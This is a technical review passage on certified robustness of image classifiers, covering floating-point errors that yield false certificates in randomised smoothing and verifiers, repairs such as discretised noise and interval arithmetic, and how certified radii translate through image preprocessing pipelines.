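Gaussian smoothing adds random noise to each pixel, and a base classifier can use these gaps to work out the original pixel value. Voráček and Hein's simplest example has a single pixel and a fixed number a = 210/255. The base classifier takes the noisy value x, subtracts a, adds a back, and outputs 1 if the result is exactly x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, the output would always be 1. In floating-point arithmetic, it is nearly always 1 if the original pixel value was a, and often 0 if it was something else.

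With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the base classifier assigned practically every copy of the pixel 210/255 to class 1. The program then certified a radius of 1.26, which covers the whole pixel range from 0 to 1. But the base classifier assigned only 46 per cent of the noisy copies of a black pixel to class 1, so the smoothed classifier puts black in class 0, even though black is only 0.82 away from the certified pixel.

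The radius of 1.26 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and more cautious than the usual Clopper–Pearson bound. Clopper–Pearson would have certified 1.9. Drawing more copies would only make the false certificate larger, because the error doesn't come from sampling.

### A false certificate for a whole test set

The same check works on pictures. A base classifier can store a picture and apply the check to all 3,072 colour values of a noisy copy, returning 1 only if every value passes. With σ = 1, the smoothed version receives a certified radius of 3.8 at the stored picture. Voráček and Hein tried this with every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set. For each one, raising 512 randomly chosen values by one level, a change with an ℓ2 norm of only 0.09, reduced the share of noisy copies that passed to 20 per cent or less.

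They then merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two and built a classifier that appears perfect on 1,000 test pictures. It stores all 1,000 pictures with their labels. If a noisy copy passes the check for one of these pictures, the base classifier returns that picture's label. Otherwise it looks only at the first colour value and chooses a class by whether it is above 127. Ordinary smoothing gives this classifier a certified accuracy of 100 per cent at a radius of 3, with an error rate of 0.001 per certificate.

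Every one of these pictures still has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The attacker shifts the first colour value by 240 levels, up or down depending on the class, and lowers all the others by one level. The copies then no longer match the stored picture, and the first colour value decides the class. This can push values outside the pixel range, for example from 0 to −1, but clipping them should not stop the attack. Subtracting and adding 0 changes nothing, so black values always pass the check. The false certificates therefore matter in the realistic setting too.

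A dishonest manufacturer could build such a classifier deliberately, though nobody would train one by accident. The check needs only linear layers and ReLU units, the standard parts of a neural network. Voráček and Hein suggest that the manufacturer could combine this classifier with a normal one that handles all pictures outside a known or leaked test set. They compare this to the cars whose software recognised a laboratory emissions test. The system would get excellent results when an inspector certified it on that test set, and it would work normally for customers.

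### Why the two noise distributions barely overlap

Smoothing works because a picture and a slightly altered version of it produce mostly the same noisy copies. Suppose an attacker changes half of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture by two levels each, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.31. In exact arithmetic with σ = 1, the two distributions of noisy copies overlap by about 88 per cent, so the votes on one picture contain a lot of information about the votes on the other.

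In floating-point arithmetic this is no longer true. Voráček and Hein searched for pairs of pixel levels, at most two apart, whose possible sums differ the most. For nearly every level above the darkest few, they found a partner that could have produced less than 99 per cent of its noisy values. This small difference accumulates over the thousands of values in a picture. If 1,536 values each have a 99 per cent chance of being compatible with the altered picture, the chance that all of them are is 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 0.0000002. The chance that even one of 100,000 noisy copies of the original could also have come from the altered picture is therefore only about 2 per cent.

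The smoothing theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, and this generality is a weakness when numbers are rounded. A classifier that ignored the last few binary digits of its input would behave almost as the theorem predicts, but the theorem also has to hold for a classifier that uses only those digits.

### Sampling the rounded picture directly

Rounding each noisy copy coarsely before classification nearly solves the problem, because it removes the digits that reveal the original pixel. With errors of about 10⁻⁸ and rounding steps of about 10⁻², an error can change the rounded value only if the unrounded one is extremely close to a halfway mark. Voráček and Hein estimate that no value is that close in about 99.7 per cent of noisy CIFAR-10 copies, but in only about 86 per cent of noisy ImageNet copies. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the errors are around 10⁻⁴, the problem would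 remain. The noise itself is a second source of error, because standard programs produce Gaussian noise by transforming uniform random numbers in floating-point arithmetic, and the result doesn't exactly follow the distribution assumed in the theorem.

Their repair avoids both problems by never adding Gaussian noise to a picture. If the network will see only rounded values, the program can draw the rounded values directly:

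1. Choose a range of whole levels wide enough for almost all noisy values. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it extended 1,530 levels beyond each end of the pixel range.
2. For each whole number j, compute the probability that Gaussian noise rounds to j. This is the area under the normal curve between j − ½ and j + ½. Use software that can calculate to any desired number of digits.
3. Divide the integers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 into blocks whose sizes match these probabilities.
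4. For each colour value, draw a random 64-bit integer, find its block and add the corresponding j to the stored level. Replace any result outside the chosen range by the nearest end.

Rounding normal noise to whole colour levels gives a discretised normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, or about 64 levels, roughly 0.6 per cent of draws leave a colour value unchanged. All the additions involve whole numbers of moderate size, which floating-point arithmetic adds exactly. The existing theorem still applies because the rounding step counts as part of the base classifier, and the radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

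The only remaining inaccuracy is that the true boundary between two blocks usually falls between two integers. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance that any draw lands on such a boundary is below four in a million. The program can detect these draws and count the affected copy as a vote against the top class. The method also assumes perfectly random bits, but computers generate pseudo-random ones. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness.

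After the repair, the program certifies a radius of 0.6 in the single-pixel example, which is correct because the black pixel is 0.82 away. For ordinary networks the results hardly change. In the main comparison, which used 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, certified accuracies with and without the repair differed by at most 0.004, or two pictures. In another comparison the gap reached 0.01, in favour of the repaired version. Drawing different noise would be expected to cause differences in both directions, so the results show no sign that these networks had been receiving false certificates.

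Certification also takes about the same time, provided that the program draws one set of noise and reuses it for every picture.

| Data | Noisy copies | Standard smoothing | Repaired, noise reused | Repaired, new noise each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing the noise does not raise the error rate of any single certificate, but one unlucky draw of noise can affect many certificates at once. Computing the table of probabilities takes another four to six minutes, once for each noise level.

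Quantised pixels make this proof easier to repair, although quantisation breaks the proofs for gamma correction. Every stored level is a whole number, so the distribution of noisy values around level 100 is the distribution around level 0 moved up by 100, and one table serves all 256 levels. Real-valued inputs can fall between the levels, and each value would need its own table. The program can instead round the input to a fine grid, certify the rounded input and subtract the rounding distance from the radius. For an input with 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 1/1,000, this reduces the radius by at most 0.028. (Voráček and Hein give 0.055, but their own formula yields half that.)

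### Integer-only smoothing

Another way to avoid floating-point errors is to compute only with integers. Many phones and small devices run networks whose weights and intermediate values are 8-bit integers. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) adapted smoothing to such networks in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*. They add noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which takes only grid values and gives each value h a probability proportional to e^(−h²/(2σ²)). On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, they report accuracy comparable to ordinary smoothing and four to five times the speed.

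They considered rounding ordinary Gaussian noise instead, but rejected this because they thought the effect of the rounding would be too hard to calculate precisely. Voráček and Hein's repair uses this kind of rounded noise, which they call a discretised normal distribution, without needing that calculation.

Voráček and Hein also dispute the proof for the discrete Gaussian. Lin and colleagues compute the radius as in ordinary smoothing, but with the inverse cumulative distribution function of the discrete noise, which changes in jumps. If σ equals one level, the noise is at most 0 with probability 0.70 and at most 1 with probability 0.94, so the inverse function returns 1 for every vote share in between. The proof uses the returned value to define a region of noisy pictures, then assumes that the region's probability equals the vote share. But vote shares of 0.75 and 0.90 give the same region,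 and its probability cannot equal both.

Even if the theorem could be repaired, it would certify only certain radii. The nearest pictures that differ from the original in two values are √2 levels away, and a method that moves in whole levels cannot match that distance. When the noise is many levels wide, the jumps are small compared with the radius, so the practical error may be small. But the published proof doesn't bound that error, and the discretised normal distribution gives the ordinary radius without the gap.

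### Rounding in the calculation of the radius

Rounding errors can also occur when the program computes the radius. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to obtain false certificates from two network verifiers. They adjusted the brightness of test pictures until they lay almost exactly at the certified distance from the decision boundary, where a tiny error can change the result. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test pictures.

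The problem is easy to see in a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and chooses a class by the sign of the result. The exact distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, but rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger. The attack moves x straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then searches many neighbouring floating-point vectors for one that crosses the boundary while its perturbation still appears to be within that radius.

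The length of the perturbation is also rounded, so a perturbation that appears to be within the certified radius may actually be outside it. The weak threat model requires the perturbation's computed length to be no larger than the computed radius, while the strong threat model requires this of its true length. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, which should be zero in every case.

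| Classifier | Weak threat model | Strong threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| MNIST network with a mixed-integer verifier | 15.83% | not tested |

The search found an adversarial example for 9,671 pictures. The verifier wrongly approved 1,531 of these pictures, or 15.83 per cent, at the exact distance of that example. Jin and colleagues also report a success rate of up to 21 per cent against randomised smoothing on MNIST. This result is doubtful because Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce it. They also note that the attack apparently judged success by a simple majority of random votes and tried many candidates. Some candidates near the boundary will lose such a vote by chance.

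Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not reliable, because the error depends on the size of the numbers and on how many operations the program performs. In an extreme example with inputs in the billions, Jin and colleagues measured errors of around 1,000. They propose interval arithmetic instead, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, the attack's success rate against random linear classifiers fell to zero in both threat models.

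For image files, most of these violations would probably disappear without any repair. The attacks depend on perturbations whose length differs from the certified radius only in distant decimal places, and 8-bit images are too coarse for that. The distance between two such images is always √m/255 for some whole number m. Near a radius of 0.3, the possible distances are about 0.00003 apart, so an error in the thirteenth decimal place almost never brings another image inside the radius. A program can also eliminate the error in the length by comparing m with the limit in integer arithmetic.

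### Rounding inside the network

Lipschitz certificates and bound propagation analyse the network's formula, but the deployed network computes that formula with rounding at every step. Voráček and Hein expected the errors to stay tiny in Lipschitz networks, because these networks are built not to magnify small changes. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* with a certifier that calculates in exact fractions, so that only the network's rounding could cause a failure.

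A search over all floating-point inputs found false certificates for three ordinary networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search restricted to 8-bit images found none.

Murray then tampered with the weights of the MNIST network, adding a constant of one million to every unit of the last hidden layer and a correction to the output layer that cancels it. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million lie 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys much of the small signal that distinguishes the classes. The network still labelled 98.33 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with 98.40 before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 pictures at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found another 8-bit picture within the radius to which the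 network gave a different label. After similar tampering, it found 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 per cent of the certificates issued there. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this, because rounding can make the output jump however close two inputs are. Murray instead leaves the constant L unchanged and adds two error terms. Let m̂ be the computed gap between the highest score and a rival's score at the picture x, and ε the radius to certify. The new condition is

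m̂ − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every rival class. E₁ bounds the difference between the computed gap and the exact gap at x. Subtracting L·ε gives a lower limit on the exact gap anywhere within ε of x, and E₂ bounds the difference between exact and computed gaps there. The certifier derives both terms layer by layer from the weights, and also checks that no number becomes too large to store. A second version runs the network once in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the measured differences to tighten the bounds.

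The table shows how much certified accuracy this costs in 32-bit arithmetic. EMNIST contains handwritten characters and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

| Data | Radius ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
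| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is small everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy falls by more than half without the measurement. The error bounds grow with the norm of the input, which is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 but only 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST task. Network size does not explain the difference, since both networks have the same architecture. The search found no false certificate for the untampered CIFAR-10 network at this radius, so the drop reflects cautious bounds rather than images an attacker could exploit.

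Correcting for rounding does not reduce the number of images certified in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies none. The correction lowers certified accuracy more for bound propagation. When Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier, GPUPoly's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent, even with an incomplete allowance for 32-bit rounding. A computer has checked Murray's proofs but not the program that issues the certificates. The tests cover only fairly small networks without convolutions, so the effect on larger image classifiers is unknown.

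### The order of the additions

Interval arithmetic and exact fractions protect a verifier against its own rounding errors, but the deployed network may round differently from the one the verifier examined. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network's exact formula, from practical soundness, which concerns the numbers the deployed system produces. Those numbers depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch.

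One example adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴, then subtracts 2²⁴. In this order, every step is exact and the result is 512. Interval arithmetic in the same order gives a range that contains only 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴ instead, 32-bit arithmetic rounds away each added 1 and the result is 0, which is outside the range.

Szász and colleagues used sums like this as hidden switches in an MNIST network. When the switch flipped, the network's accuracy fell from 98.11 per cent to 0.11 per cent. In PyTorch on a graphics card, one version failed when it processed pictures one at a time but worked in batches of ten. All ten verifier configurations missed at least two of the switches. One of the two depends on whether the network runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The other is the 512-term sum, which none of the eight tested combinations of software, hardware and batch size triggered.

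The study offers no sound verifier. It suggests that one would need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed and known order of operations. It also mentions an alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to bound. Murray's error terms partly solve the problem, because the underlying bound on a sum of products holds for every order of addition, but they do not cover specialised hardware that merges several operations into one rounding step.

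Smoothing is less exposed to this problem because the network's rounding errors count as part of the base classifier, so the certificate applies to the network as it ran during certification. Running the deployed system on another processor or with another batch size may slightly change the base classifier, and could change it completely if the network contains a hidden switch. To be safe, a defender should collect the certificate's votes with the same hardware, software and batch size as the deployed system.

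## At which point of the image pipeline does a certificate apply?

A certificate normally applies to the tensor that enters the network after all other processing. An attacker usually acts several steps earlier, on a file, a camera or an object in front of the camera. To find out how large a change the certificate covers at that earlier step, a defender has to translate the certified radius back through every step in between.

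In a typical system, light from a scene passes through a lens to a sensor, which measures its brightness at each pixel. The camera corrects exposure and colour, applies a tone curve and compresses the result into a file, usually a JPEG. The receiving program decodes the file, resizes or crops the picture, normalises the values and passes them to the network.

### Carrying a radius back

Suppose a step increases the ℓ2 distance between any two pictures by at most a factor of L. Pictures within R/L of each other before the step are then within R of each other after it, so a radius of R after the step guarantees a radius of R/L before it. The table applies this rule to common steps. Its rounding row repeats the earlier deduction for changes made before storage.

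| Step | Largest effect on an ℓ2 perturbation | Radius before the step |
|---|---|---|
| sRGB tone curve | multiplies it by 12.92 | R/12.92 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | adds √d/255 | R − √d/255 |
| Cropping | leaves it unchanged | R |
| Resizing by nearest neighbour | leaves it unchanged | R |
| Resizing by averaging k × k blocks | divides it by k | kR |
| Dividing by a fixed number s | divides it by s | sR |

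Most image files use the sRGB curve to convert light into stored brightness. The curve is steepest near black, where it makes a small change in light almost 13 times as large in the stored brightness.

The last row matters because many ImageNet programs subtract a fixed average from each colour channel and divide the result by a fixed standard deviation for that channel. The smallest of these standard deviations is 0.224, so a radius of 1.0 on the normalised values guarantees a radius of only 0.224 on the pixel scale from 0 to 1.

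### Resizing by averaging

Suppose a program shrinks a picture by replacing each block of k × k pixels with its average. If an attacker changes the k² values of one colour in a block, the average changes by the sum of these changes divided by k². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the change in the average is at most 1/k² times the sum of the squared changes. Adding this up over all blocks and colours shows that averaging reduces the ℓ2 norm of the attacker's change by at least a factor of k. The reduction is larger if increases and decreases within a block cancel.

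Reducing a photograph from 896 × 896 to 224 × 224 pixels gives k = 4, so a radius of 2.0 at the small size becomes 8.0 at full size. This assumes the program keeps the decimals after averaging. If it rounds the small picture to 8 bits, the defender must subtract 1.52 from the 2.0 before multiplying by 4, and the full-size radius is only about 1.9.

A perturbation of norm 8.0 spread evenly over the large photograph changes every value by 1.3 levels, as does one of norm 2.0 spread evenly over the small photograph. The larger radius therefore does not mean that the attacker must change each value more. In the ℓ∞ norm, averaging gives no gain.

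Smoothing can achieve the same gain without the deduction for rounding. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation kσ to the full-size picture and then averages the blocks. Averaging k² independent random numbers divides their standard deviation by k, so the network receives noise of standard deviation σ, as it would if the defender had added the noise after resizing. The vote is therefore the same, but the radius is kσΦ⁻¹(p_A). As before, any later rounding counts as part of the base classifier.

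This also resolves a worry Cohen and colleagues raise, that smoothing might be less useful for large pictures because the radius in their theorem does not depend on the number of pixels. They reply that larger pictures remain recognisable under stronger noise, and illustrate this with the same photograph at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels.

### Resizing that skips pixels

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies some pixels and ignores the rest. When it shrinks an image from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224 pixels, it copies about one pixel in 21. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels produces a perturbation with the same norm before and after resizing, so the radius stays at R.

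Plain bilinear resizing is only slightly better. It computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones, however much the picture shrinks. The gain is 2 when the new pixel falls midway between all four, because their weights are then equal, but there is no gain when it falls exactly on an old pixel. A certificate has to use the worst position, which for this reduction gives a factor of about 1.15 under the usual alignment of the two grids. Averaging over the full area would give at least 4.57.

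Image-scaling attacks exploit the pixels that downscaling ignores. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) shows a picture of a dog that turns into a cat when a program shrinks it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that such attacks would succeed even against a network that resists adversarial examples. The network correctly labels the shrunken picture it receives, but a person looking at the full-size image sees a completely different one. A certificate around the shrunken picture still holds, but it doesn't protect against this attack.

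The remedy is to resize with a method that uses every pixel, such as area scaling. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels during shrinking, completely stopped the attacks it studied and reduced performance by a couple of per cent. Only some of the resizing methods in popular machine-learning software were vulnerable by default.

### Normalisation that depends on the picture

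Some programs normalise each picture by its own mean and standard deviation. An attacker can then influence the normalisation. No single factor L holds for all pictures either, because dividing by a very small standard deviation can enlarge a perturbation without limit.

For one known picture, however, geometry gives an exact answer. Let s be the standard deviation of its d values. Subtracting the mean leaves a vector of length s√d, and dividing by s stretches it to length √d. Every normalised picture has this length, so an attack can only turn the vector. A perturbation of norm r can turn it by at most the angle whose sine is r/(s√d). A certificate of radius R on the normalised values therefore guarantees

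r = sR · √(1 − R²/(4d))

on the original ones. The square root is practically 1 for an image of normal size, which leaves r ≈ sR. With R = 1.0, a photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25 gets a radius of 0.25, and a hazy one with a standard deviation of 0.05 gets only 0.05.

Normalisation is harder to handle with bound propagation. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego et al., 2026) explains that a verifier would need its own approximations for the variance, the square root and the division. The paper also proves that any ball around a normalised input contains points that no real input could produce, because normalised values always have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A certificate for the whole ball is still valid, but stricter than necessary.

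### JPEG compression

If the attacker uploads a JPEG file, the certificate applies directly to the decoded picture, which is also a digital image. Applying it is harder when another program, such as a messaging service, compresses the picture after the attacker has altered it.

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, which describe patterns from coarse to fine. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step. The conversion preserves ℓ2 distances in a grey picture, but the rounding can add up to one full step to the difference between two coefficients. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the steps range from 10 to 121, with a root mean square of about 67. For a grey 224 × 224 picture, the worst-case deduction is therefore 67 · 224/255, or about 59, which is far larger than any radius quoted so far.

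As with rounding, a defender who controls the compression can avoid the deduction by adding the smoothing noise before compressing. But the program then has to compress every noisy copy, and the network has to recognise the compressed images.

### Attacks on whole pipelines

The effect of preprocessing on an attack depends on whether the attacker knows about it. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) tested attacks in which the attacker submits images and sees only the resulting label. A single preprocessing step made standard attacks, which ignore preprocessing, up to seven times less effective.

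The table shows results for one attack, HopSkipJump, against a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet. Each number is the average ℓ2 norm, measured at the original image size, of the smallest perturbations the attack found. In the resizing rows, images are reduced from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224 pixels.

| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
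| Resizing, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resizing, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The nearest-neighbour row closely matches what the geometry predicts. An unaware attacker spreads the change over all the pixels, including the 20 in every 21 that the program ignores. This should multiply the norm by 1,024/224, or 4.57, raising it from 3.6 to 16.5. An aware attacker changes only the pixels the program uses and does almost as well as with no resizing. Sitawarin and colleagues first attack the small picture, then use a matrix formula to compute the smallest full-size change that produces the attacked small picture. For bilinear resizing, the aware attack needs a perturbation 1.7 times as large as without resizing, which is between the limits of 1 and 2.

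JPEG compression made the network easier to fool in this test. This may be partly because a tiny change can push a coefficient past the halfway point between two rounded values and come out much larger. Compression also removes detail and may leave some photographs closer to the decision boundary before the attack begins. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label, compression again reduced the size of the perturbations HopSkipJump needed, but slightly increased it for another attack.

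Keeping the preprocessing secret offers little protection. In tests on models from Hugging Face, Sitawarin and colleagues needed about 50 queries to identify a common resizing method and about 630 when they considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels. They could then reuse what they had learned in every later attack on the same system.

Ignoring the pipeline can also make a classifier look much weaker than it is. The study by Fink and colleagues gives an example from CERN, though it measures attacks on sensor readings over time rather than certificates for images. At the Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles into an absorber, and a neural network helps operators align the crystals by classifying readings from two radiation monitors. The program normalises each window of readings by its own mean and standard deviation, then pads it with zeros to a fixed length.

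Fink and colleagues modelled plausible noise as a part that both monitors share and a smaller part that is independent for each. They compared attacks within this model with a naive attack that could change any normalised value, including the added zeros. They then ran every result through the deployed pipeline and counted an attack as successful only if its result respected the noise model and changed the label. The table gives the share of 296 test windows for which the attack failed.

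| Attack | Reported by the attack tool | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline and realistic noise | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Naive, with results renormalised and zeros restored | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Naive, without correction | 9.5% | 76.7% |

The gap between 9.5 and 79.4 per cent is about 70 percentage points. Most of the naive attack's apparent successes were inputs that the real system could not produce, or that no longer fooled it.

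Even the 79.4 per cent may be too high, because both naive attacks have lower figures after the check. If the check was equally strict in every row, these attacks found valid perturbations that the full-pipeline attack missed, and true robustness is at most 66.9 per cent. A certificate would give a lower limit on robustness, but the normalisation step was an obstacle to formal verification.

### Attackers who reach the light or the sensor

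Muravev and Petiushko write that attackers can rarely alter the original signal, but researchers have done it. Some have fooled classifiers by projecting light onto road signs and other objects, and others have changed a camera's pictures by directing electromagnetic interference at its sensor. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) considers a compromised camera that adds the perturbation itself, before any preprocessing.

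Projected light and interference require equipment near the scene or the camera, so these attacks are probably much rarer than attacks that edit files. Where they are a realistic threat, the published radius has to be converted back through more steps of the pipeline. For example, a radius of 2.0 at a stored 224 × 224 picture, already down to 0.48 after rounding, falls to 0.037 when converted to the values before the sRGB curve. Automatic exposure would need its own bound, because a bright light in one corner can change every pixel.

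The claim also applies only to attackers. Weather, lighting and vibration act on the scene or the camera, so the signal is the natural starting point for certifying robustness to accidental changes.

### Certificates for a moving camera

As with rotations, a certificate for a moving camera can cover a range of parameters, here the camera's position and direction. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do this for flat objects such as road signs and runway markings. Two photographs of a flat surface from different positions are related by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight. Its matrix is

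H = K(A − t·nᵀ/D)K⁻¹,

where K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, A is the camera's rotation and t its shift, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and D is the surface's distance. The method has four steps:

1. For every pixel of the new picture, use the homography to find the matching point in the original, and interpolate its value. This gives the pixel's value as a curve that depends on the camera's movement.
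2. Sample the curve and fit straight segments below and above it.
3. Use a limit on the curve's steepness to find how far it could cross these segments between the samples, and shift them by that amount. The segments are then valid bounds for the whole range of movement.
4. Pass the bounds for all pixels to a verifier, which checks that no picture within them gets a different label.

On CIFAR-10, the method certified 69 per cent of pictures when the camera could roll by up to 5 degrees, which only rotates the picture, compared with 7 per cent when it could turn sideways by the same angle. On MNIST, certified accuracy for sideways turns fell from 76 per cent at 1 degree to 25 per cent at 5 degrees and zero at 10. The method certified no traffic signs for any movement, although many of those runs timed out.

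Durand and colleagues also tested a network that shows pilots whether a runway is visible. They certified 16 per cent of its test pictures for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. Its developers had not trained it for robustness, and the bounds in step 3 include some pictures that no camera movement produces, so the network may be more stable than these percentages suggest. Both percentages are still far below what an aircraft system would need.

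The homography is exact only if the surface is flat, nothing blocks the view and the lens distortion is known. For pure rotations, the scene need not be flat. The method also resamples an existing photograph, whereas a camera that moved would take a new one, with different sensor noise and rounding and perhaps fine detail that the first photograph missed. The certificate covers the new photograph only if the pixel ranges are wide enough to include these differences.

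Hu and colleagues instead smooth over camera movements. Their method starts from the scene itself and can handle objects that are not flat, but Durand and colleagues note that it requires a point cloud, a set of measured 3D positions of points in the scene. Hu and colleagues also contributed a test based on indoor point clouds to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The test's images measure only 32 × 56 pixels, and example movements are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. These tiny ranges give an idea of how hard the problem is for deterministic verifiers, but they are weak evidence about smoothing. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends work on camera changes from labels to a robot's actions.

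### Certification and security

The position paper by Cullen and colleagues examines the gap between a proof and a deployed system. They argue that users may take the word "guarantee" to mean general protection and neglect other security measures, in which case certificates would provide "security theater". They also warn that a certified radius can help an attacker, because it shows where no adversarial example exists and so narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would not stop an attacker who has a copy of the model and can compute the radius.

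Cullen and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that even partial protection improves security. They accept this but think misplaced confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are still a research topic for technical users, so explaining them to the public can wait. They answer that technical users also need to know the limits, and that non-technical decision-makers will rely on the results. Their first answer depends on how people behave, and they present no measurements of this. They call for research on it, for comparisons of how much computation different methods need, and for shared, audited software like the OpenDP project for data privacy.

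The same certificate has a different radius at every step of the pipeline, which makes the concern about presentation more pressing. For example, if a program averages 4 × 4 blocks of an 896 × 896 photograph and keeps the decimals, a certificate of radius 1.0 on normalised ImageNet values has a radius of 0.22 for the resized picture and 0.90 for the uploaded file, and it gives no guarantee for the light that reached the camera.
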